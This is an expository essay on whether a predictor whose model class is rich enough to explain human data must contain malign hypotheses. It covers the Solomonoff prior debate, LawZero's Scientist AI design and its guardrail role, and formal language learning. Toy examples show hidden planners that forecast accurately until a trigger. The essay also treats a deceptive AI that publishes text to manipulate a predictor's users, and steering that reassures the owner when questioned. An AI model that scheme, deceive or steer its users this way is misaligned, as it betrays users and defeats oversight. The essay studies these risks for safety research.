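# Must a model class rich enough to explain human data include malign agents?

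## The dilemma and the ideas it rests on

In Bayesian prediction, a learner gives each candidate explanation of its data a weight and uses those weights to average the candidates' forecasts. Statisticians usually work with a handful of candidates. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a version in which any computer program that could have produced the data is a candidate, and shorter programs start with more weight. AI safety researchers took an interest in the method because a machine that only explains and forecasts looks less dangerous than one that acts.

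This idea runs into trouble when the data come from people. People plan, bargain and lie, so a program that forecasts what they will say or do seems to need to do some planning itself. But a collection of programs rich enough to include planning may also contain programs in which a planner chooses the forecasts to serve its own goal. Such a program would forecast accurately only as long as accuracy served that goal. If it had enough weight in the average, the averaged forecast would serve that goal too, even though nobody gave the learner a goal. Researchers disagree about whether a predictor can model human planning without including programs like these, and the disagreement depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

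### How a Bayesian predictor works

In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule, usually a program, that takes whatever the learner has seen so far and gives a probability for each thing it might see next. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses the learner can consider. The designer fixes this set in advance, and data cannot add to it.

Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a starting weight, its prior. A simplicity prior sets this weight by description length, the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down, and halves it for each extra bit. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts with 1/1,024 the weight of a 10-bit one. The weights have to fall at least about this fast because the number of possible bit strings doubles with each extra bit, and the sum of the weights would otherwise grow without limit.

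Data then change the weights. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that actually came. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior:

posterior(h | data) = prior(h) × P(data | h) / Σ prior(h′) × P(data | h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the class. The forecast is an average over the same class, with the posterior as weights:

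P(next | data) = Σ posterior(h | data) × P(next | h, data)

Suppose a buyer makes the same offer to a market seller every morning and wants to forecast whether he will accept. Her model class contains three rules. The coin rule gives acceptance a probability of 0.5 every day, and the habit rule gives it 0.9 every day. The steering rule comes from a planner who wants to keep the buyer at home on the eleventh day, when she intends to bring an unusually large order. It gives acceptance a probability of 0.1 on that day and copies the habit rule on all others, because a rule with a bad record would have no influence. The three rules take 2, 4 and 6 bits to describe, respectively. A real steering program would need far more, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short. The seller accepts on each of the first ten days.

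| Rule | Length | Prior | Probability of ten acceptances | Posterior | Forecast for day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 bits | 76.2% | 0.001 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Habit | 4 bits | 19.0% | 0.349 | 79.3% | 0.9 |
| Steering | 6 bits | 4.8% | 0.349 | 19.8% | 0.1 |

The coin rule began with three quarters of the weight but has lost nearly all of it, because it gave this run of acceptances a probability of about one in a thousand. The habit rule and the steering rule made identical forecasts for ten days, so the data do not distinguish them. Their weights are still in the four-to-one ratio that the two extra bits set at the start, and a thousand more days of identical forecasts would not change it.

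On the eleventh morning the averaged forecast is 0.009 × 0.5 + 0.793 × 0.9 + 0.198 × 0.1, or about 0.74. With only the coin and habit rules in the class it would have been 0.90. If the buyer sets out whenever the forecast is 0.8 or better, the steering rule is enough to keep her at home, even with only a fifth of the weight. If she sets out whenever the forecast is above 0.5, the rule has no effect on what she does. Under the 0.8 threshold, she also misses the chance to collect evidence against the steering rule. Had she gone and had the seller accepted, the rule's share would have dropped from 19.8 to 2.7 per cent.

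### When the truth is in the class, and when it is not

A learning problem is realizable when the true process is in the hypothesis class, and misspecified when it is not. If the seller follows the habit rule, the buyer's problem is realizable, and there is a guaranteed limit on how much worse she forecasts than the rule itself. The habit rule's prior is 4/21, so her averaged forecast gives any run of data at least 4/21 of the probability that the habit rule gives it. A forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The buyer's total loss therefore exceeds the habit rule's by at most log₂(21/4), about 2.4 bits, however many years she forecasts. In general, the excess is at most the description length of the true hypothesis.

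This is a strong result, and people often cite it in favour of the method. But it limits the total error, not when errors occur. The misleading forecast on the eleventh day would add 0.29 bits to the buyer's total error if the seller accepted, which is well within her limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a bad forecast on the one day that matters.

Misspecification removes even that much. Suppose the seller accepts and refuses on alternate days, which none of the three rules describes. The coin rule gives each day's outcome a probability of 0.5, while the habit rule alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, a geometric mean of 0.3 a day. The coin rule therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and the buyer forecasts 0.5 every morning forever, even though the seller's pattern is easy to predict. She can't detect the problem from the calculation, because the weights still add up to one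 and the posterior looks as settled as it would if she had found the truth.

The most extreme solution is to use a universal class, which contains every computable hypothesis and therefore any process that a computer could in principle imitate. The usual construction, which Mark Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, takes all Turing machines (idealised computers, each with a fixed program) that print a string of symbols, and weights each by its description length. The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the machines that print it. To forecast the symbol after 0101, we compare the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. No computer can compute this sum exactly, so any real system has to approximate it.

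Description length also depends on the language used. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10, in which a programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Programs in it can still be short, because it keeps Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is therefore to write it in ordinary Python, put it in quotation marks and pass it to exec. For the same reason, the lengths of the shortest programs in two universal languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter, which is fixed but may be large. Xu also warns that if python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it.

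### Planners inside hypotheses

A planner is a computation, such as a chess program that searches ahead, that compares the consequences of possible outputs and picks the one that best serves a goal. A hypothesis can contain a planner for the innocent reason that it describes someone who plans. Suppose the seller holds out for more money when the market is busy. A fourth rule could represent him as weighing today's price against the chance of a better offer tomorrow, and forecast whichever choice comes out ahead. The seller is then a modelled agent, meaning an agent that a hypothesis describes as part of the world. The computation compares his options according to his goal.

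In a malign hypothesis, such as the steering rule, a planner chooses the predictions themselves for their effect on whoever uses them. "Malign" is a technical term here and implies neither spite nor inaccuracy. The steering rule was as accurate as the habit rule for ten days. The intended hypothesis, by contrast, fits the data by describing the real process, and its predictions are not chosen for their effect.

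Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while behaving as expected until deviating serves that goal. The toy example is a little misleading about what scheming requires, because its rule specifies the day of the deviation, which takes extra bits. A planner that reasons about its situation does not need that instruction. Xu observes that simulated agents can arrive at the strategy "predict well first, exert influence later" from their goals, without any part of the program stating it.

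Xu illustrates hypotheses of realistic size with the task of forecasting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. A second simulates the whole Earth and reads off that person's typing, and a third does the same but simulates the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. All four could match the typing so far. The larger simulations are not obviously longer programs, because the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to state than the arrangement of a room, although locating the typist then takes many bits. In the fourth program, the forecast comes from a simulation run by beings who might care what the reader of the forecast does next.

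A model class admits a malign hypothesis if it contains one, and malign hypotheses dominate if they hold enough posterior weight to control predictions. The two are often confused in discussions of the subject. The weight needed depends on the decision. One fifth was enough for a buyer with a threshold of 0.8, but would not have been enough if the threshold had been 0.5.

### Where the worry arose, and why it matters for Scientist AI

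The worry goes back to a 2016 blog post in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what the universal prior actually looks like. He argued that some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves, and that this life could work out that somebody relies on such a prior and try to influence it. Christiano later conceded that the post had been "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story in a discussion under Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen disputes that malign models make up the bulk of the prior, chiefly because the inhabitants of a simulated world could not know which features of that world the program prints. He makes an exception for programs that someone has deliberately engineered to contain such manipulators. Christiano and Cohen therefore largely agree that the prior includes malign models,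 but disagree about whether those models dominate it.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but researchers have proposed building a system on the same plan, which makes the problem harder to treat as purely abstract. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains data with theories and uses them to answer questions. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect and gives each a posterior weight. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of the answer, averaged over the theories. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next and has no persistent goals. Its designers foresee using it as a tool for scientists, as an aid to building more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' proposed actions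 when the probability of harm is too high.

The method is the same as in the market stall example, but on a larger scale. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it, and the forecast averages over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want the family of theories to be "expressive enough", so they set no limit on description length. The sum over theories is too large to compute, so a neural network approximates it.

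Much of the data comes from people. The system is supposed to treat a sentence X in its training text as the fact that someone wrote X, and then look for what caused them to write it. Possible causes include the truth of X and the writer's intentions. A theory that explains text this way has to include some account of what writers want.

A small distortion could also do the most damage in a guardrail. A guardrail compares an estimate of harm with a threshold, as the buyer compares her forecast with 0.8, so a hypothesis that lowered just one estimate below the threshold would let the action through. Bengio and colleagues cite Christiano's post and discuss the concern that the posterior may include hypotheses with hidden goals. They reply that even ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and that planning would use computation the network needs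 for accurate prediction. They add that the threat needs more research.

A second paper by many of the same researchers, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the assumptions explicit. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting how agents behave from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes, and they intend the design to do the first without the second. They also require the problem to be realizable, meaning that the class must contain at least one correct causal model. In support, they point to the generality of their language for theories, which allows natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. For this they rely on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The resulting class is very nearly universal, and they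 adopt it for the same reason that universal classes are attractive, which is that so broad a class should contain a correct model. The paper then offers a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor.

### Four premises

The case against any such predictor can be laid out in four steps.

1. Explaining human data needs a class that is universal or close to it.
2. A class that rich contains planners.
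3. A class that contains planners contains malign hypotheses.
4. Containing malign hypotheses is enough to make predictions unsafe.

The first three premises imply that any model class rich enough to explain human data includes malign hypotheses. The fourth is needed to conclude that those hypotheses are dangerous. Together, the premises leave the designer with a dilemma. The designer can restrict the class and lose the ability to explain people, or keep it rich and let in the steering rules. Escaping the dilemma requires rejecting at least one premise, and each rejection has a drawback.

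Someone who rejects premise 1 believes a smaller class is enough. They have to describe that class and show that it fits more than the routines of one seller in one market, because a predictor would also have to explain companies negotiating contracts, governments bluffing, and text that AI systems now write. Alternatively, they can accept a misspecified class and argue that its errors are tolerable. To do that, they need to know what the errors are, and the buyer who forecasts 0.5 forever has no internal sign that she is making any.

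Premise 2 must be true if the class is literally universal, because a planner is a computation and the class contains every computation. It can fail only for classes that are nearly universal in some weaker sense, for example because a limit on running time rules out any long search through consequences. Anyone who rejects the premise must hold that rules which do not plan can predict the results of human planning. The habit rule does this for a seller with settled habits, but for the rejection to hold, it would also have to keep predicting correctly when the market changes and the seller reconsiders.

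Someone who rejects premise 3 allows hypotheses to contain planners, but only as modelled agents. A literally universal class also rules this out, because for any program that contains a planner, it includes a somewhat longer program that uses the planner to choose forecasts and prints its choice. Rejecting the premise therefore requires a machine-checkable restriction on the form of hypotheses that distinguishes predicting an agent's choice from letting an agent choose the prediction. It also requires some assurance that the language has no equivalent of exec, which would allow a hypothesis to run forbidden programs stored as quoted text.

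Rejecting premise 4 means granting that malign hypotheses are in the class but denying that their presence alone settles the question. The 2025 reply by Bengio and colleagues argues this way, as does Cohen's. This position requires an upper limit on the weight of malign hypotheses, or on the harm they can do with the weight they have. The forecast in the market example is sensitive to that weight. There, the steering rule is two bits longer than the habit rule. If it were ten bits longer, it would hold about a thousandth of the weight and move the eleventh day's forecast by less than 0.001. If it were two bits shorter than the habit rule, it would hold four fifths of the weight, and the forecast would fall to 0.26. A limit proved for the exact posterior would still have to hold for the neural network that approximates it.

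## Describing an agent and being steered by one

Someone who accepts that a rich class contains planners (premise 2) may still deny that it must then contain malign hypotheses (premise 3). They then have to distinguish a planner that represents a person in the world from one that chooses the forecast, even though the two can share almost all of their code.

### A world model and an output rule

It helps to split a hypothesis into a world model and an output rule. The world model represents whatever the hypothesis treats as the source of the data, and the output rule turns the state of that model into a prediction.

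For example, a shop might order bread each evening using a learner's forecast of how many loaves customers will buy the next day. One of the learner's hypotheses, the customer hypothesis, has a world model of the households nearby. Some households buy a loaf every day out of habit. Others check the supermarket's price and buy wherever bread is cheaper, or buy double before a holiday because the shop will be closed. Comparing prices and preparing for a closure are modest kinds of planning, so this world model contains planners. The output rule adds up the loaves the modelled households buy and returns the total, which is 40 on an ordinary day.

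The steering hypothesis uses the same world model but adds the shop's owner. For the first sixty days, the owner orders by his own judgement and only keeps a record of the forecasts, while the output rule reports the household total. On day 61, satisfied with the record, he starts ordering the forecast amount. If a forecast is more than ten loaves away from 40, he assumes it is a mistake and orders 40. From then on, a planner in the output rule works out what he would order in response to each possible report. A report of 40 leads to an order of 40, a report of 50 to an order of 50, and a report of 60 to an order of 40. The planner's goal is large orders, so it picks 50. The households still buy 40, so ten loaves go stale.

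Sales of 40 then count against the steering hypothesis, and its weight falls each day. A planner with a longer horizon might therefore hold back until one very large order, perhaps for a street festival, was worth the loss of influence.

Planners affect the forecast in both hypotheses. In one, households choose which loaves to buy, where and on which day, and the total only reflects those choices. In the steering hypothesis, the planner chooses between possible reports, ranking them by what the owner will do after reading them.

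### A preference with all else equal

Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting agents honestly from making predictions to influence outcomes. This distinction applies to the whole system, not to each hypothesis. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the design it describes, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the criterion for telling which of the two a system does. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by "preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else being equal". A chess engine meets the definition because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier, trained to give high probability to the labels it observes, does not, but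 it would if someone artificially doubled the weight on one class.

Suppose the shop's records support sales of 30 and sales of 50 equally well. The customer hypothesis gives each a probability of one half, but the steering hypothesis, once the owner relies on it, gives nearly all the probability to 50.

One lopsided forecast is weak evidence of a goal, however, because a hypothesis with no planner that overestimates demand would be lopsided in the same way. A better test changes the consequences of the forecast but not the customers' demand. Suppose the owner grows suspicious and, for forecasts between 30 and 50, starts ordering 80 minus the forecast. The household total is still 40, so a hypothesis that merely overestimates demand does so by the same amount as before. But the planner's report drops from 50 to 30, because a report of 30 now produces an order of 50.

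Bengio and colleagues turn the criterion into a mathematical condition, which they call consequence invariance. They consider every relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is invariant if, for all such σ and every question about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a whole number z that moves one step left or right at each tick. The published forecast changes the chance of a step to the right. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast probability of a rightward step from z exceeds one half. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor must have b(−z) = −b(z), and therefore b(0) = 0. A rule that drives z towards +5 from both sides fails because it has to push right at 0. A rule that drives z back to 0 passes because it is its own mirror image,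 a gap they acknowledge. If z were the number of loaves above or below a shop's usual order, the condition would rule out a goal of larger orders but not a goal of keeping orders as they are.

Consequence invariance has a more serious limit as an answer to premise 3, because it is a condition on what a learner does with its hypotheses, and a learner can meet it while averaging over hypotheses that have preferences. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior always satisfies the condition. Their proof needs only that the data lie in the past, where relabelling cannot change them, and that relabelling preserves the prior. It therefore works for any prior, including one that gives the steering hypothesis most of the weight. Such a prior is not symmetrical between large and small orders, so the definition does not allow the relabelling that would expose the preference. They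 concede that the condition provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

Forecasts that change what they forecast complicate matters further. Suppose full shelves attract passers-by, so that the shop sells 40 loaves when it stocks 40 and 50 when it stocks 50. Either forecast comes true if the owner follows it. Bengio and colleagues require a published value q to remain the prediction once the effect of publishing it is taken into account:

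q = Q(y | x, do(report q))

The *do* operator marks the report as imposed from outside, not as evidence about the past. The equivalent equation for the shop has two solutions, 40 and 50. A planner with a stake in large orders could report 50 every day and never be wrong, so no amount of sales data would lower the planner's weight.

The Scientist AI design takes this choice away from the predictor. The predictor answers only hypothetical questions, such as how many loaves would sell if the report were 50. Separate code that people can inspect then picks between the consistent answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking whichever answer commits to least about the future. They also say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

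### How a predictor and a planner combine

The steering hypothesis looks contrived. A short construction shows what a model class would have to lack to exclude it while still including customers who plan.

Hypotheses are programs that output forecasts, and they are built from smaller programs. The building blocks are closed under composition if any of them can take another's output, or the other program itself, as input. They are closed under branching if, for any test and any two programs, there is also a program that runs one when the test succeeds and the other when it fails. Write x for the history of observations so far. Suppose the class supplies three programs:

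- g(x), a good predictor, such as the customer hypothesis;
- r(x, f), a prediction of what the owner will order after history x if he reads forecast f;
- p, a planner, which takes a list of options and a way of scoring them and returns the option with the highest score.

The first is included because the class would be useless without it, and the second because the owner is also a person and the class is supposed to explain people. The third is premise 2. The construction then goes as follows.

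1. Give p the possible forecasts as its options and r as its scoring program. The result is s(x), the forecast that leads to the largest order. This step uses composition.
2. Make s(x) the output of a hypothesis. The planner's options were already forecasts, so its choice needs no translation. This step uses composition again, to connect the planner to the output.
3. Build a test t(x) that succeeds when the owner's last seven orders all equalled the forecasts. It needs only a comparison and a count, joined by composition.
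4. Define h(x) as s(x) when t(x) succeeds and g(x) when it fails. This step uses branching.
5. On every history where t fails, h and g give the same forecast. Until the trigger, therefore, P(data | h) = P(data | g), and no evidence can separate them. This step uses no closure property, only Bayes' rule.

So h is in the class. The argument doesn't depend on bread or on how g works, and any goal whose achievement the class can predict could replace large orders. It shows that the class contains a malign hypothesis, but it doesn't settle whether such hypotheses dominate, since the extra code in h somewhat lowers its prior weight.

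Scientist AI's hypotheses allow the same construction, although they have a different form. Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as a program that takes the name of a variable, such as tomorrow's sales, and returns an equation for it in terms of its causes and random noise. The program can be any length, so composition and branching are both available. The learner uses every causal model in the same way, to compute the probability of a statement, so there is no separate output rule that could contain a planner. But the equation for tomorrow's sales could contain one instead. In a rich enough language, one can always relabel all of h as a world model and add an output rule that copies its result. The split between world model and output rule is therefore a useful way to describe a hypothesis, but fixing the output rule does not by itself keep planners out of the forecast.

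Two requirements in the same paper do not rule out h. The first forbids published forecasts from being causes of data already collected, and h departs from g only after those data are in. The second requires every future variable to share its equation with some past variable. This excludes an equation that changes on a set date, but it permits a single equation that is the same on all days and has "the owner is following the forecast" among its causes, even if that cause was absent throughout the sixty days of data.

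A restricted class has to break at least one of the first four steps. Giving up branching would also remove the customer who goes to the supermarket if bread is cheaper there. It might not even work, because a class without branching can still approximate it. Polynomials are closed under composition but not under branching, since a curve that follows one polynomial up to a point and another after it is generally not a polynomial. But over any bounded range, a polynomial of high enough degree can imitate the switch arbitrarily closely, except in a narrow stretch around the changeover. An approximate h would harm the shop nearly as much as an exact one. Giving up composition would remove the customer who comes early because she expects the owner to run out.

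A rule about the form of hypotheses would therefore most naturally apply to the second step, which connects the planner to the output. The rule cannot stop all planners' choices from affecting the forecast, because the household total is made up of planners' choices. It would have to forbid only planners whose options are themselves forecasts. The case of a forecaster who lies shows the problem with this narrower rule.

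### A forecaster who lies

Suppose the shop's wholesaler sends out a weekly newsletter with a demand forecast, which he inflates because he earns money on every loaf. The learner has to predict the newsletter as well as the sales. A faithful hypothesis represents the wholesaler as comparing possible forecasts by the orders they would bring in, and it outputs the one he would pick, say 50. The newsletter then arrives with a forecast of 50, as predicted. This is the intended hypothesis for the newsletter, and it has almost the same code as the steering hypothesis. A ban on planners whose options are forecasts would exclude it.

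Predicting that the newsletter will say 50 is honest, but giving the owner 50 as a forecast of how many loaves customers will buy misleads the owner exactly as the wholesaler intends. LawZero's design keeps the two predictions separate by processing the training data so that a sentence counts only as something that someone wrote. The newsletter's 50 goes in as the wholesaler's claim, while a till reading goes in as a fact. A hypothesis that includes the wholesaler's profit motive among the possible causes of his claim can then predict 50 for the newsletter and 40 for sales.

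Much depends on whether the processing works, and Bengio and colleagues state what it must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. The other weak point is the meaning of statements that the learner never observes to be true or false. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to reveal what it has learned rather than what a person would say.) He answered that the meaning of such statements might drift from the one people intend, a possibility he had arguments against but could not completely rule out.

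The case is harder when the liar is targeting the predictor's own users. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes people who ask a predictive model to suppose that a full solution to AI alignment appears a year from now, and to predict its text. The model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that published the text to manipulate the model's users. That AI needs no access to the predictor. It only has to publish something that would manipulate users if an earlier model predicted it and showed it to them. The prediction will not match the text exactly, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that even a best guess could be dangerous.

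Here the hypothesis describes its author correctly and the output rule only reports, but a planner has still chosen the text for its effect on the reader. Removing hypotheses from the class would not help, because the accurate hypothesis causes the problem. Asking a different question might help. For example, the shop owner can ask about sales instead of the newsletter.

In reply to the general worry, Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model came to dominate, they argue, people could find it by asking the system to explain its data. A hypothesis that correctly represents a malicious agent would also predict the harm the agent does, which would raise the system's estimates of harm and make it more likely to withhold its answer. This reply works well for the wholesaler, because a hypothesis that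 represents his motive will also predict stale bread if the owner follows his advice. It works less well against h. When the owner asks whether following the forecast will leave him with stale bread, the same program answers, and a planner with a stake in his orders has reason to reassure him.

### A customer who finds out

The steering hypothesis contains a branch that somebody could in principle find by reading the code. A detailed enough model of a person may not need such a branch. Suppose a hypothesis simulates a regular customer closely enough to reason as she does, and its output rule reports the loaves she takes. She would like the shop to stock more rye. The simulated woman works out that a shop is ordering bread based on what she does, so she starts taking rye loaves she would otherwise have left. The output rule has not changed, and banning branches in output rules would have no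 effect, because the branch is in her reasoning.

Whether the hypothesis has gone wrong depends on the real customer. If she knows that the shop studies its sales and buys extra rye to keep it in stock, she is steering the shop, and the hypothesis is right about her. But if she goes on buying white bread, the simulated customer no longer represents a real person, and a planner is choosing the forecast for its effect on the owner. That fits the definition of a malign hypothesis, even though every part of it began as an accurate description.

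An exact simulation could not diverge in this way. The simulated woman would have the same experiences as the real one and make the same decisions. If she suspected she was in a simulation, the real woman would suspect it too and act accordingly, so the forecast would still be correct. The simulated woman can diverge only if she has evidence that the real one lacks. That evidence might be a detail the simulation gets wrong or a question nobody would ask a real customer. Any usable model of a person is approximate, so such evidence is quite likely to exist, though she would still have to notice it.

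She would also have to know which of her actions the output rule uses. Michael Cohen makes this point against Paul Christiano about whole simulated universes, where the inhabitants have little evidence about this. The point is weaker for a shop, because someone who has worked out that a shop is using her to forecast sales can guess that it counts her purchases.

### A table with no planner in it

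In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. It does no thinking when it answers. We could replace the steering hypothesis h with a similar table by running h on every possible history of sales and orders and recording each forecast. The table would match the household total until the owner relies on it, then give whatever forecast raises his orders. It would behave exactly like a schemer, but nothing would compare consequences while it was in use.

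If h produced the table, a planner chose the forecasts earlier, and the hypothesis is malign in the ordinary sense. But a class that contains every table of this size contains this one whether or not anybody compiled it. If nobody did, no planner chose the forecasts, and a definition that refers to a planner's choice does not cover the table, even though the owner is left with the same stale bread.

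A behavioural measure treats the two tables alike. Bengio proposes to measure agency by how reliably a system achieves a goal despite chance and opposition, expressed as the number of bits needed to specify actions that succeed. His example is the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200, which corresponds to about 664 bits. For the shop, suppose one report in twenty raises the order without making the owner suspicious. Thirty days of successful steering would then score about 130 bits, whether the reports came from a planner or a table, because the score measures only the actions. A short planner can produce any number of well-chosen actions.

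In their safety theorem, Bengio and colleagues also count a predictor as dangerous if using it raises the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, regardless of its internal mechanism. This definition is more useful for protecting the shop, but the mechanism still matters for deciding which model classes contain such behaviour.

A class with no planners can still contain h's forecasts as a table, so defeating premise 2 does not exclude steering. But the table would have to be enormous. If the shop can sell anything from 0 to 99 loaves a day, there are 10^20 possible sales records for ten days, and reliable steering needs an entry for nearly all of those in which the owner is following the forecast. A table with a single list of thirty reports would be short, but it would fail as soon as the customers or the owner did something the list did not allow for. A tightening limit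 on length would therefore exclude the full table long before it excluded a planner that could work out the same entries as needed.

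## How rich a model must be to explain human language and behaviour

The construction of the steering hypothesis began with a program that predicts people well. According to Premise 1, only a universal hypothesis class, or one close to it, is large enough to contain such a program. Linguists and psychologists have tried much smaller classes on human data, sometimes with great success. How well a small class does depends on the kind of data and on what counts as an explanation.

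### Explanation as predictive loss

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on nine days out of ten and walks on the tenth, with no pattern to the walking days. Nobody can do better than to give the bus a probability of 0.9 every morning, but even that forecast has a loss, because the outcome is uncertain. Write p for the true probabilities and q for a forecaster's. The forecaster's average loss is

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

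The first term, the entropy, is the loss of a forecaster who knows p. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss from forecasting with q instead, and it is zero only when q equals p. Studies of human choice mostly use natural logarithms, which make the commuter's entropy 0.325. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day has a loss of 0.693, an excess of 0.368.

For premise 1, a class explains the data if it contains a hypothesis whose excess is close to zero. The hypothesis's loss must be close to the lowest the noise allows, but it doesn't have to predict every choice. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling because they often think of it as the highest accuracy a model could reach.

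The limit depends on what the forecaster can see. If the commuter walks exactly when an app shows that the bus is late, anyone who can read the app can forecast the walking perfectly. The class then needs a rule that connects the app to the walking. More informative data can therefore require a richer class, even though the behaviour is the same.

### Grammar

Linguists can ask precisely how rich a class must be. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into levels by the form of their rules. At the lowest level, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check whether a sentence is grammatical. At the next level, called context-free, the machine also has a stack, which is a pile of notes that can grow to any height but can be read only from the top. The highest level allows any rules that a Turing machine could follow, so it is the grammatical counterpart of a universal class.

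A machine with a stack can process nested clauses. In "the mouse the cat chased escaped", the last noun goes with the first verb, so the machine can put each noun on the stack and take the top one off when it reaches a verb. Swiss German can instead pair the first noun with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence against the context-freeness of natural language*, used clauses such as "mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche" ("we let the children help Hans paint the house"). Case marking shows which noun goes with which verb, because "let" takes an accusative object and "help" takes a dative one. Native speakers reject the clause if Hans is in the accusative.

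The proof simplifies the language until only this pattern remains:

1. Replace each "d'chind" (the children) by a, each "em Hans" by b, each "laa" (let) by c and each "hälfe" (help) by d. Replace the fixed words at the beginning, middle and end of the clause by w, x and y, and everything else by z.
2. Keep only strings in which w, some a's, some b's, x, some c's, some d's and y follow one another in that order.
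3. Because each verb needs an object in the right case, the remaining strings are exactly those of the form w aᵐ bⁿ x cᵐ dⁿ y.

The first two steps turn any context-free language into another context-free language. But the result isn't context-free, so Swiss German can't be either. A stack can't handle the result, roughly because when the machine reaches the c's, its record of the a's lies under its record of the b's. It has to discard the record of the b's to check the c's, and then it has nothing to check the d's against.

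Shieber interviewed four speakers separately about 62 clauses in shuffled order. They agreed on the great majority, though he concedes that this was not a controlled experiment. His argument depends on the case endings. Dutch has the same crossed order without them, so its strings need little more than equal numbers of nouns and verbs, which a stack can check (Kallmeyer and Bladier 2018, *Parsing Beyond CFG*).

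Human grammar therefore lies above the context-free level, but perhaps only slightly. Many computational linguists hold that mildly context-sensitive grammars are enough to describe it. *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs*, a set of lecture slides, treats this as a hypothesis that linguists still challenge. These grammars allow a limited amount of crossing dependencies between words, and a computer can still parse a sentence in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its length. The class is still far smaller than the class of all programs.

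One objection to Shieber's proof applies to premise 1 as well. The proof assumes that speakers could go on adding nouns and verbs without limit, but their judgements weaken not far beyond three embedded clauses. If the limit were five, or even a hundred, the construction would be context-free. Shieber accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion, writing "Down this path lies tyranny", because the same reasoning would make every natural language finite. He objects to replacing a general rule with a list of its cases. He suggests that the best grammar may be a powerful one, with the limits coming from the machinery people use to learn, parse and produce sentences.

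Grammar is also only a small part of what a predictor has to explain. "We let the children help Hans paint the house" and "we let Hans paint the house" are both grammatical, and no grammar can predict which one a parent will say to a neighbour who has just seen the newly painted house.

### Learning a language from examples

Even if a small class contains the right grammar, a learner might not be able to find it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that hears the sentences of a language one at a time, without corrections, and eventually hears every sentence. After each sentence the learner names a grammar. It succeeds if, after some point, it always names the same correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

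To see why, suppose an adversary chooses examples from the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on. The adversary repeats a until the learner guesses that the language is {a}, which a learner that can identify every finite language must eventually do. The adversary then includes aa until the learner guesses {a, aa}, then includes aaa, and so on. The learner keeps changing its guess forever, even though every string in the infinite language eventually appears. The theorem applies at every level of Chomsky's hierarchy, because even the lowest level contains all the finite languages and some infinite ones.

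Many theorists concluded that children must start with a much narrower class, fitted closely to human languages. In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi instead gave their learner a universal class with a simplicity prior and changed the assumptions about the examples. The main change, as *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) describes it, is that the sentences come from the parent's own way of producing speech rather than from a worst case. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) notes that negative results in this field often rely on samples designed to mislead the learner, as Gold's adversary does.

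With that change, the guarantee for Bayesian predictors applies, and the true hypothesis is the process that produces the sentences. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) reviews extensions of the result to judging grammaticality, producing sentences and linking forms to meanings.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, points out that Chater and Vitányi's learner only has to succeed on data from a computable probability distribution. Limiting the possible data sets allows more possible languages, so the result replaces one restriction with another. The paper adds that learning every computable language is still not feasible, and that Chater and Vitányi are more cautious on this point than Piantadosi.

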